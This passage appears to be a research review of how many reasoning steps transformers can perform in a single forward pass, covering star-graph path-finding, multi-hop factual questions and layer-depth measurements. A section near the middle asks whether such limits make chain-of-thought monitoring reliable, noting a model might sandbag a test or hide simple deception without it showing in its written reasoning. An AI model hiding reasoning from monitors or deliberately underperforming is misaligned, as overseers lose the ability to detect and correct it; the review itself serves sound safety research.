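| Eight-layer transformer from scratch | 100,000 | 3 edges | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 edges | all five |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 edges | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 edges | all five |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 edges | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 edges | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

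All the models except the first were pretrained language models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned. In these results, a model almost always either solved a setting nearly perfectly or did no better than chance.

The gaps in the last column are hard to explain by a lack of layers. With five-edge arms, Qwen 3-32B had a skill of 0.99 on graphs with four or five arms, but about zero on graphs with two or three. A backward chain takes the same steps regardless of the number of arms, so a model with enough layers for the larger graphs also has enough for the smaller ones. GPT-4o similarly failed at five edges with four arms but succeeded with three and five. The paper gives one score per setting, and repeated runs might well have filled some gaps and opened others.

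The larger models also trained on fewer graphs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Each GPT-4o run used only 100 graphs, each repeated ten times. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its limit, but they doubt that data alone would be enough, because the failures were abrupt and larger datasets did not remove the limit in the open models.

They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they tested it by prompting. It beat chance on arms of up to seven edges with three solved examples in the prompt, and up to five edges without examples. The five-edge limit depends heavily on the criterion. With ten arms of six edges and no examples, GPT-5.4 got 25 of 100 graphs right, one short of the threshold. Its reported skills at that length imply about 207 correct answers out of 500 across all five arm counts, seven standard deviations above the 138 or so expected from guessing.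 The model clearly had some ability at six edges that the test did not count.

The training curves of the small transformer show two different failures, either of which can leave the final score near chance. Accuracy first rose to 1/k as the model learned to name any neighbour of the centre. It then jumped to nearly 100% in successful runs but stayed at 1/k in failed ones. In the failed runs, the training loss kept falling while the loss on new graphs rose, so the model was memorising its 100,000 training graphs. With ten arms, the model did not even learn to name a neighbour reliably, and its skill was slightly negative.

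### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

The small transformer's ceiling of three edges is far below its depth bound of seven, and Xu and colleagues found that models with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four edges. If each step took two layers, that would explain the ceiling for eight layers, since one is used for set-up and the other seven would reach ⌊7/2⌋ = 3 edges. But 16 layers should then reach seven edges and 32 should reach 15. Wider vectors and more heads did not help either. With eight heads, the model even failed on five arms of three edges, which it had solved with one head.

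Another training method let a model with the same eight layers solve longer paths. The model first learned to write out the whole path from the goal back to the centre's neighbour. Xu and colleagues then removed the written nodes one at a time, starting at the goal, until only the answer remained. On graphs with two arms, the model could then solve arms of four, five and six edges in a single forward pass, so the earlier failure on two arms of four edges came from training.

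At seven edges, the model trained in this way got no graphs right. A breakdown in training seems a more likely cause than a depth limit, because accuracy was also zero on shorter paths, at four edges with ten arms and at five edges with four arms. A depth limit could produce the score at seven edges, which is close to the depth bound, if the chain stopped early and the model output the chain's last node.

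The large models provide the clearest evidence. Xu and colleagues took the version of each model trained on the hardest setting it could solve and tested it on other lengths without further training. Qwen 3-32B, trained only on five-edge arms, still beat chance on eight-edge arms, but a version trained directly on six-edge arms did no better than chance. The model's layers can therefore carry out more than five steps, since the weights from five-edge training do so. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. The abstract says eight edges was the longest arm length at which any fine-tuned model succeeded, although the text implies nine for GPT-4o.

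In the same tests, models trained only on five-edge arms were nearly perfect on arms of three and four edges. Always chaining four steps back from the goal would overshoot the right node on these shorter arms, so the models must have either learned to recognise where to stop or kept some of the search ability they had before fine-tuning.

Performance fell gradually as the arms grew beyond the training length. This could mean that the model had too few layers, that each extra step added errors, or that the procedure was tuned to shorter arms. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so even the limit of eight or nine edges doesn't measure the depth bound.

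### Attention on the path

To see whether the small transformer searched backward, Xu and colleagues measured where the last position reads from. Their backtracking ratio is

backtracking ratio = attention on edges of the correct arm / attention on all edges

summed over all layers. If attention is spread evenly over the graph, the ratio is 1/k. For example, a ratio of 0.8 with five arms means that four-fifths of the attention falls on an arm that holds one-fifth of the edges.

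On four-edge arms, where the model failed, the average ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, almost exactly 1/k, where k is the number of arms. On three-edge arms, the ratios were well above 1/k when the model succeeded with three or more arms, and the attention maps showed the backward movement described earlier.

With two arms, however, the ratio was about one-half whether the model succeeded or failed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model followed one arm forward and chose the other if the goal wasn't at the end. Following a random arm would give a ratio near 1 on half of the graphs and near 0 on the rest, which averages to about one-half. Ratios for individual graphs could be used to test this explanation, but the paper reports only averages, and the attention maps for two arms showed no clear pattern. This measure is therefore poorly suited to detecting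 backward chaining on two-arm graphs.

Even a high ratio is limited evidence. It doesn't show order, which only the maps do, and three-edge arms leave room for very few steps. The ratio also covers only what the last position reads, so it would miss any stretches of the path that other positions had built up in advance, as the register tokens in the tree-search model do. Xu and colleagues did not intervene on the attention to check whether the answer depended on it.

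### Errors on the correct arm

When the arms were longer than in training, the fine-tuned models often named a node further down the correct arm, as a backward chain that stops early would. Guessing among the centre's neighbours cannot produce this error, and picking nodes at random would usually land on a wrong arm. Xu and colleagues found no such pattern in copies of the models that had never got past guessing in training.

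The share of such errors was lower in more capable models. Xu and colleagues suspect that larger models learn several strategies at once, while smaller ones rely on one, but they did not test this. The classification may contain a mistake, because the printed formula compares a node's distance from the goal with the number of arms, when it seems it should use the length of an arm. If the code used the same formula, it could have put some errors in the wrong category.

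These errors alone don't show whether the model has too few layers or has learned to take a fixed number of steps. The wrong node's position helps only when compared with the arm length used in training. A model trained on three-edge arms takes two steps back from the goal to reach the answer, so errors exactly two edges from the goal would suggest that it learned a fixed number of steps. Xu and colleagues calculated these distances but report only which arm the errors fell on.

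### Tasks that are hard to learn at any depth

Part of the reason training finds a search of three edges but misses one of four may be that partial progress does not lower the loss. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a task in which a graph is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two separate cycles of n nodes each. The model has to decide whether two given nodes are connected. They are either n edges apart on the single cycle or on different cycles.

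Every node has two edges, so counting edges doesn't help. Any n−1 edges look the same in both cases, so a model that combines fewer than n edges can do no better than guess. Abbe and colleagues define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that carries useful information about the answer, beyond how often each token occurs. For the cycle task, it is at least n.

They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance only if this number stays constant as the problem grows. In their experiments, the number of training steps rose roughly exponentially with n, even though every step used 512 fresh graphs. A model with 10 million parameters did not learn the task for n = 7 or more within 100,000 steps. They also prove that learning fails for a version with three cycles, under technical assumptions that include random initial weights and no causal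 mask.

The proof allows the number of layers to grow polynomially with the size of the problem. Abbe and colleagues point out that a transformer with that many layers can compute the cycle task, so the obstacle is finding the weights, and adding layers would not remove it.

Star graphs have a similar property. When all arms have m edges, a model has to combine at least m−1 edges before it has any information about which neighbour of the centre is right. The symmetry that makes these graphs a clean test therefore also means that training has no partial clues to build on. The theorem does not cover star graphs, and it describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it can't predict a failure at exactly four edges. It also assumes a model trained from scratch, whereas pretrained models may already be able to follow a link.

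### Practice on shorter searches

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tried to make the star-graph task learnable without changing the kind of model. He used eight-layer transformers with a causal mask and trained each on 100 million freshly generated graphs, with five runs per setting. In the plain version of the task, no run succeeded even on the smallest graph, which had two arms of four edges. Xu and colleagues' small transformer first failed at this same length, so its success at three edges is consistent with the earlier failures, which came from longer arms.

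Several changes to training made small graphs learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the answer's earlier nodes during training, so that the model had to trace more than one edge
- scoring the model at each position on all the remaining nodes of the arm, in order
- training on trees with forks along the way to the goal, then testing on star graphs
- choosing the goal from anywhere on the arm, not only its tip
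- mixing graphs of different sizes

Frydenlund argues that these changes all work because they train the model on shorter versions of the same search. If the goal is two edges from the centre, the model needs only one step back. Once it can do that, a goal three edges away takes one more step of the same kind. In the plain task, every example requires the full chain at once.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the failure on the prefix cheat, which lets a model copy the later nodes of the answer. Frydenlund replies that training can succeed without removing the cheat, since some of his successful methods leave it available. Experiments by Xu and colleagues also suggest that removing it is not enough, because their models output a single node, and so had nothing to copy, but still failed on paths of four edges.

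One of the failed methods shows more precisely where the difficulty lies. Frydenlund trained models to list the first node and the tip of every arm, in sorted order, before writing the answer. The models learned to identify both sets of nodes and to sort one of them, but not to match each first node with its tip. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching requires no choice between arms, so the difficulty was in learning to follow a single arm from end to end.

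The order of the edges also mattered. When each arm's edges appeared in sequence, though mixed with edges from other arms, the model could learn the plain task with the same eight layers. In a fully shuffled list, an edge may come before or after the one it connects to, and with a causal mask the model must learn a separate way to pass information in each case. An experimenter who used only shuffled lists could mistake this difficulty for a lack of depth.

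Small details of the set-up can also change the result. Drawing goals from anywhere on the arm worked for Frydenlund, but *The Belief State Transformer* reports that it failed. When Frydenlund returned to the original conditions, with a fixed training set, 100 possible node names and the question after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Anyone who trained just one model under those conditions would probably have concluded that the method doesn't work.

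None of the changes worked well on larger graphs, whether those had longer arms or more of them. Practice on shorter searches seems necessary, though Frydenlund leaves open why, and it is clearly not enough for graphs of every size.

### Position encodings

A transformer also uses a position encoding to represent where each token is in the prompt. In GPT-2 designs, each position has its own learned vector. Longer paths often make longer prompts, which may use positions whose vectors were never adjusted in training. The model can then fail even if it has enough layers for the search.

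Even a circuit that works perfectly can depend on fixed positions. In the tree-search model of Brinkmann and colleagues, the first layer copies the goal from position 45. One more edge in the tree adds three tokens and moves the goal to position 48, so that layer would copy the wrong token and the backward chain would start in the wrong place. This would happen even if the extra edge lay on a side branch and left the path length unchanged.

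Frydenlund describes a related shortcut. If all training graphs are the same size, the centre and the goal always appear at the same places in the answer, so the model can learn to output them by position without checking that the path has reached the goal. Mixing graph sizes in training prevents this.

A suitable encoding can also make a task easier to learn. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a model that must decide whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. If the encoding marks those bits, the model doesn't have to find them, and the researchers expect it to learn a task it would otherwise fail to learn. Two models with the same number of layers might therefore fail at different path lengths because of their encodings alone.

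Position does not explain the main failures that Xu and colleagues report, however. Their small transformer was trained and tested on graphs of the same size, so there were no new positions at four edges. The large models were tested on graphs with four arms of three edges and graphs with two arms of six, which both have 12 edges and so have equally long edge lists. Fine-tuned GPT-4o had a skill of 1.00 on the first kind and 0.08 on the second. GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt, had 1.00 and 0.66.

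### Does the ceiling make written reasoning easier to monitor?

Xu and colleagues present their ceiling as support for relying on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI system's written reasoning to catch unwanted plans. They argue that if a model can't find long procedures that run inside a single forward pass, it has to write out the steps of a complex plan, where a monitor can see them. Their conclusion is conditional on similar limits holding beyond path-finding.

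The weak point of this argument is that the experiments train models on problems of a single fixed length, which makes the search especially hard to learn. Ordinary training data contains problems of many lengths, so it gives models practice that they don't get in these experiments. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer models on mixed lengths, and those models searched 20 steps. GPT-5.4 is better evidence here, because it had ordinary pretraining and still failed at eight edges. But that is one model on one artificial task, and Xu and colleagues note that real tasks may contain clues that make a procedure easier to find.

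*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra, without written reasoning, correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a test with chains of up to ten lookups. This suggests that seven successive steps are not a general limit for current models. The result does not show how Astra would do on a star graph, because a lookup chain has no competing arms.

The same analysis estimates that Astra can solve, half the time, problems that take people about 19 minutes, with a range of eight minutes to an hour. These figures depend on ten imaginary tests of longer problems, on which the analysis assumes a score of zero. Without them, the central estimate rises to two and a half hours. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, an earlier use of the method, relied on another AI model to estimate how long people would need. Such time horizons can indicate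 a trend but don't measure the number of steps.

In one of the analysis's side experiments, appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. Like the register tokens in the tree-search model, the added numbers gave Astra more positions but no more layers, so at least some of its failures on these problems were not due to a fixed depth limit.

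*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five steps for questions about facts in its memory, compared with two to three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one series, Astra had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the name of the inventor after whom a city's airport is named. Astra was always right when the question named the city. Its accuracy was 70% when it had to identify the city as the last capital down the Danube, and 20% when it first had to work out the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace. The longer versions also require rarer facts, so failures of memory may explain part of the decline. The whole test had only 24 prompts.

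Astra may also differ from the models Xu and colleagues tested in a way that affects the depth bound itself. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and so can take more successive steps than it has separate layers. OpenAI says it limited the looping and that the total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suspects that looping helps even at that depth, because a later pass lets the model try again to retrieve facts stored in the early layers.

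*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* (2026) finds that Astra's horizon for 50% success is about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but adds that Astra can sometimes predict the result of a long, simple calculation from statistical regularities without doing every step. These results may therefore overstate how many steps Astra performs.

The monitoring argument also depends on how many hidden steps would be dangerous. Subramani guesses that a model would need about zero to three steps of hidden reasoning to deliberately underperform on a test, and many more to escape human control. If that is roughly right, a model limited to five edges, the ceiling Xu and colleagues found in fine-tuned models, could still deceive in simple ways without showing it in its written reasoning.

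## How many layers one step takes in pretrained language models

The depth bound of L−1 edges assumes that every layer after the first performs one step. That was realistic for the small tree-search model, which learned only to find paths. A pretrained language model uses the same layers to write prose, recall facts and do arithmetic, and it may need several of them for one step. Its limit could then be far below L−1 edges, and a drop in its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many layers a step takes.

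### Why a general model may not use every layer

A step in ordinary language can involve more work than a step along an edge. In the path-finding task, an attention head only has to match a node name and copy in the neighbour. To get from a song to its singer, a model may have to assemble the title from several tokens, connect it with the relation in the question, retrieve the fact from its weights and move the result to the position where it is used next. Each of these operations depends on the one before, so they may take several layers.

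Other tasks also need the same layers. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so a model that climbs one edge per layer has to learn the same step separately in each one. Every layer without the step reduces the number of edges the model can climb. But a copy in every layer takes up a large share of the weights for a procedure that most text never requires, and training on other tasks discourages this.

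The accuracy curve depends on how the model combines chaining with its other computations. If only some layers perform the chaining step, accuracy should still collapse suddenly, but at a shorter path length. If every layer performs it in the same vectors as other computations, the maximum path length stays the same but each step becomes less reliable, so accuracy should decline gradually. The model also has to detect that a prompt calls for chaining. If chaining starts only after that, the early layers can't contribute to it, but they can if the model starts chaining immediately and discards the result when the prompt turns out to need something else.

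### Where two factual hops take place

Most measurements of how many layers a step takes come from questions about facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to make two hops, from the song to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and from him to Yoko Ono. The hops run forward from the named entity, and the query contains no goal from which the model could work backward, so such experiments can measure the layers a step takes but can't test whether a model chains backward.

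Biran and colleagues built 82,020 queries and removed those that a model could answer without the named entity or without the first relation. They then used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from one position and layer into a separate prompt, where the model describes the entity that the vector encodes. They looked for the bridge entity at the end of the song's name and for the answer at the end of the query. For queries that the models answered correctly, these are the average layers at which each first appeared:

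| Model | Layers | Bridge entity | Answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 3.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 8.5 |

The gap is only a rough estimate of how many layers a hop takes, because it includes any layers in which the model makes no progress on the question. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of these queries and the answer in 71% to 86%, so the two averages cover partly different queries. In three of the six models, the bridge entity appeared at the final position in a later layer, on average, than the answer. This is odd if the model must have the bridge entity there before making the second hop.

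The researchers also examined queries that a model got wrong even though it answered both hops correctly when asked separately. They suspected that the model found the bridge entity too late, in layers that no longer held the second fact. To test this, they recorded a vector in a later layer, ran the same query again and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model could process it with layers it had already used. This back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the position.

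A query counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, so some repairs may be luck. The timing also only partly fits the explanation, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed queries than in successful ones in four models but earlier in the other two. Still, the repairs suggest that many failures come from where a fact is stored, not just from the total number of layers.

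*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a model trained from scratch. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about 2,000 invented entities and on two-hop combinations of 95% of these facts. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations of the same facts had not yet exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training. On combinations of the remaining 5% of facts, which the model had seen only individually, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

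Wang and colleagues exchanged activations between inputs and found that the model completed the first hop by layer 5 and the second between layers 5 and 8. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of every fact that serves as a second hop. Training did not require the model to store the remaining 5% of these facts there, so it failed on those combinations even though eight layers were enough for two hops. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly attributes failures of the second hop to a mismatch between layers.

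Storage probably isn't the whole explanation, though. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, could not combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. Forcing the facts into the right order across the layers did not solve the problem.

Path-finding avoids the storage problem because the edges are in the prompt, where attention can read them at any layer. But even two hops within a prompt can be hard to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives the birth years of three people and pairs each with someone else born in the same year. The model must then name the birth year of one person from the second group. Without background text in the prompt, almost every model stayed within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only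 transformers with eight billion parameters did better, after training on a trillion tokens. Models of this size usually have about 32 layers, so failures at two hops are unlikely to come from a shortage of layers.

### Does a longer chain use more layers?

If each hop takes its own layer group, a question with more hops should occupy more layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly on the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on what later layers computed, although it did affect the prediction. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token. If so, only about 40 of the 80 layers are available for chaining.

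They also calculated a depth score for questions of different lengths:

depth score = Σ ℓ × e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

Here e_ℓ measures how much skipping layer ℓ affects computation at later token positions. The score is higher if the model relies more on its upper layers. It did not rise with the number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions with up to four hops, or with the difficulty of math problems. But the test used only 20 random examples for each level. Because the score measures effects on later tokens, it could also miss a chain that runs entirely at the position where the model produces its answer.

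*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. The study estimated the layer at which each model switches from computing an answer to refining it. The switch came at roughly the same relative depth across model sizes and task difficulties, and training models to write long chains of reasoning did not move it deeper. This fits with Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning in a single forward pass.

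Estimates of this switch depend heavily on the criterion. Hu and colleagues used three criteria, which put it at layers 46, 57 and 59 out of 64 for the largest base model on grade-school mathematics. For a 28-layer model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same criteria gave layers 16, 1 and 23. The first criterion measures whether a layer erases or strengthens what is already in the residual stream, while the other two compare the layer's provisional prediction with the final one. None directly measures how many layers the model could use for a chain.

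Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, used a more controlled task. Each sentence of a short story gives one family relation, and the model must name the relation between the first and last person in a single token. The stories had two to ten hops, with 100 test stories at each length. At every layer, they converted the vector at the last position into a provisional answer. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all lengths. In several larger ones, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it rose several layers earlier for the easier stories.

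This is some evidence that longer chains take more layers, and it partly contradicts the two earlier studies. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they averaged over many answer tokens and defined difficulty loosely. On ten-hop stories, the provisional answers of one model, Phi-4-reasoning, were up to 50% accurate in its middle layers. Accuracy was only 10% at the output, where the model often ranked a blank line above a family relation. An experimenter who saw only the output could mistake this failure for a depth limit.

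Fine-tuning shows more directly how other tasks limit the available layers. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated every weight, the models lost their general language ability. When they used LoRA, a method that makes limited changes, and applied it only to the attention weights, the models kept that ability. The fully tuned models used many more layers to combine relations from different sentences than the LoRA models, which still used their early layers to assemble words from tokens.

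Models fully fine-tuned on stories of up to ten hops did not generalize well to stories of 11 to 15 hops. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned to use all their layers, leaving none for the extra hops. But LoRA models with the same number of layers kept their accuracy on the longer stories, so the architecture had enough depth for them.

Their success also suggests that a hop can take fewer layers than the gaps in the table indicate. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so a single chain of 15 hops could use at most 2.4 layers per hop. The true number may be higher, because the longer stories contain more siblings, and a sibling relation usually leaves the answer unchanged. The model could also merge several relations in parallel.

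### Three and more factual hops

The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes an internal chain of thought spread across a transformer's layers. On this view, the bridge entities should appear one after another, followed by the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. When Llama 3 8B answered two-hop questions correctly, the bridge entity appeared at the named entity's position in layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the end of the question in layer 10.1. With four hops, the answer appeared in layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity in layer 5.6.

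This order is hard to reconcile with a chain that reaches the answer only after all the bridge entities. Liu and colleagues propose that the model recalls likely answers early from the wording of the question, then selects among them in deeper layers. Patchscopes can be unreliable in early layers, but the reversal on four-hop questions remained after the researchers filtered its output. Disturbing the early layers at the end of the question had a strong effect on the older GPT-J and a much weaker one on Llama 3 8B. The early answer may therefore matter little in the stronger model, even though Patchscopes can detect it.

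Their counts also show how accuracy changes with length when the model can answer every hop separately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

Neither model shows a sudden collapse. However, some correct answers may not come from a chain, because a model can learn to associate the named entity with the answer if both appear in the same training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose two entities might have appeared together in training.

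Larger models show a steeper decline. Redwood Research found that Gemini 3 Pro, without written reasoning, answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%. If every hop were equally reliable and errors were independent, the two-hop scores would imply about 46% and 17% on three hops. The extra decline might come from limited depth or from harder facts. The developers have not published these models' layer counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a predicted maximum for them.

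### From a measured gap to a predicted maximum

For models with known layer counts, the formula for layer groups gives a prediction. Suppose that the first bridge entity appears in layer b and each further hop takes g layers. The set-up and the first hop are then complete by layer b, and

reach = 1 + ⌊(L − b) / g⌋

This is the earlier formula with s = b − g. For Llama 2 13B, it gives 1 + ⌊(40 − 7.7) / 9.2⌋ = 4 hops, so the model should fail at five. In this case s is slightly negative because the first hop took fewer layers than the gap between hops.

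The result depends on assumptions that the measurements do not settle:

| Assumption about Llama 2 13B | Layers per hop | Last layer available | Predicted reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer can contribute to a hop | 9.2 | 40 | 4 |
| Later hops are as fast as the first | 7.7 | 40 | 5 |
| The last seven layers only write out the answer | 9.2 | 33 | 3 |
| The upper half only refines the prediction | 9.2 | 20 | 2 |

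All four assumptions are defensible. For example, the third fits Biran and colleagues' finding that the MLPs in this model first strongly promote the predicted word around layer 33. So a failure starting at three, four, five or six hops would match one of the assumptions. For Llama 3 70B, the predicted reach is 15 hops if every layer is available but only four if the upper half is not.

This flexibility makes a match much weaker evidence. In the earlier example with ten possible lengths, a match with one exact prediction favoured the depth bound by 10 to 1. If the depth hypothesis allows four of those lengths with equal probability, a match favours it by only 2.5 to 1.

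Measurements vary even for a single model. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity in layer 8.9 and the answer in layer 13.5. Liu and colleagues used the same method on other two-hop questions and found the bridge entity in layer 4.6 and the answer in layer 10.1. The formula gives a reach of six hops from the first pair and five from the second. If only the lower half of the layers is available, both estimates fall to two or three hops. The model's 41% accuracy on four-hop questions is consistent with a reach of five or six hops, but also with two or three if shortcuts explain the correct answers.

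Comparing models of different depths may not resolve this. Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers their models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, but they trained those models from scratch on the task. In pretrained models, a hop may take more layers when the model is deeper. Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the activations of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a 28-layer one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The deeper model seems to spread much the same computation over more layers. If a hop takes one-seventh of the layers in both models, both can make seven hops, and a real depth limit would appear at the same number of hops in each.

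## Experiments that separate a depth limit from its rivals

A pretrained model has a fixed number of layers, and outsiders often can't inspect its training data, so an experimenter can vary little except the question. With a small model, the experimenter can also change the depth, the training data and the network's internal state, one at a time. The effect of each change on the cutoff (the longest path the model reliably solves) depends on what causes the cutoff.

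Suppose that a six-layer model solves star graphs with arms of up to five edges and guesses on longer ones. It may chain backward or forward at one edge per layer. It may merge stored stretches of path but have learned to do so only up to five edges. Training may have failed to teach it longer searches for some other reason, or it may rely on a shortcut that stops working on longer arms. These explanations predict different results:

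| Change | Backward chain | Forward chain | Merging | Training limit | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a layer, keep the training paths | One edge further | One edge further | Up to twice as far | No change | No change |
| Run a looped model for one more pass | One edge further | One edge further | Up to twice as far | No change | No change |
| Let the model write out the path | Much further | Much further | Much further | Often further too | Often further too |
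| Stop other positions from storing chains | No change | No change | Falls to L−1 or less | Depends on the method learned | No change |
| Add arms that lead into the goal | Gets worse | No change | Little change | Depends on the method learned | Depends on the rule |
| Hide the goal's edge in layer 2 | Fails | No change | Partial loss | Depends on the method learned | Depends on the rule |

The first two rows assume that each step takes one layer or one pass. The last three rows do not specify a result for a model with a training limit, because such a model still needs some method for short paths.

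### Adding layers

An experiment that varies a model's depth has to keep the training paths the same, because longer training paths could move the cutoff on their own. Sanford and colleagues did this with models of two to six layers, and each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops the model could follow, as merging predicts.

Yao and colleagues found a pattern closer to a single chain. They trained models with two to five layers on the smaller of their two datasets of invented facts, where guessing gives about 2%:

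| Hops | Training questions | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80,000 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

If success means at least 90% accuracy, three layers handle two hops, four handle three and five handle four, so the cutoff is L−1 hops for L layers. But Yao and colleagues elsewhere count 80% as success, and by that standard four layers handle four hops. Full doubling would let three layers handle four hops, but the three-layer model got only 38% of four-hop questions right.

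Yao and colleagues call these results preliminary, with good reason. The models that failed still scored far above 2%, so they must have used some method other than completing the chain or guessing. The researchers also increased the amount of training data with the number of hops. The amounts they chose were enough for a 12-layer model, but a shallower model may need more.

Training data can matter as much as depth. After training on 40,000 four-hop questions, the 12-layer model answered 9% of new ones correctly, and after 80,000 it answered 96%. Varying the depth with only 40,000 questions would probably have shown failure at every depth up to 12. On the larger dataset, the same model needed two million four-hop questions, but 100,000 were enough if it was first trained on two-hop and then three-hop questions. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less.

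The theorem that Yao and colleagues prove about depth can't explain the cutoffs in the table either. It puts the number of layers needed for k hops at

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits per value, d the vector width and H the number of heads. For the GPT-2 design with 768 values per vector, 12 heads and 16 bits, 8pdH is about 1.18 million. The theorem therefore requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. It also assumes that attention does not depend on the entity in the question.

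In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) tested models with up to 128 layers. Each problem gives some facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C", and the model has to decide whether a further statement follows. The proof depth is the number of rounds of forward chaining it takes to reach the statement. Proof depths went up to six in the training problems and 12 in the test problems.

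On one test set, an eight-layer model that answered directly was right 86% of the time within the training range and 63% beyond it, where guessing gives about 50%. When it wrote out a proof first, it scored 97% and 87%. Deeper models closed the gap between the two methods within the training range, but writing a proof first still worked better beyond it, as expected if the limit comes from training.

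Vompa and Tammet needed far more than eight layers to close the gap, which fits none of the simple algorithms. Six steps should take about seven layers with a single chain and about four with merging. They describe the required growth in layers as essentially exponential and don't fully explain it.

Shortcuts may have hidden part of the depth limit, even though Vompa and Tammet added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers to make superficial clues less useful. When every rule had a single condition, two-layer models scored between 84% and 86% at every proof depth from two to six. Two layers can't follow six steps by chaining or by doubling, and either method should do worse as proofs get longer. When every rule had three conditions, the accuracy of four-layer models fell gradually from 89% at two steps to 60% at six, so the curve has no clear cutoff to compare with L−1.

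### Running a looped model for longer

An experimenter can add depth to a looped transformer without training new weights by running its shared block of layers more times. The cleanest test is to train the model with eight passes, freeze its weights, and then run it with nine or ten. If it then solves longer paths, further training can't explain the improvement, so the model had already learned the step and only lacked passes.

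If the extra passes don't help, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have learned to stop after eight passes, or a ninth may damage the vectors that the readout uses. The model must also keep its answer once it finds it, because continuing past the right node would give a wrong answer on short paths.

Comparisons between looped and ordinary models usually fix the number of passes before training, which makes them a weaker test. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, compared the two kinds of model on the k-hop task of Sanford and colleagues, with 256 letters per sequence:

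| Model | Layers applied in total | 16 hops | 32 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, one pass | 1 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 layer, six passes | 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 3 layers, one pass | 3 | 97.2% | 73.0% |
| 3 layers, two passes | 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 6 layers, one pass | 6 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

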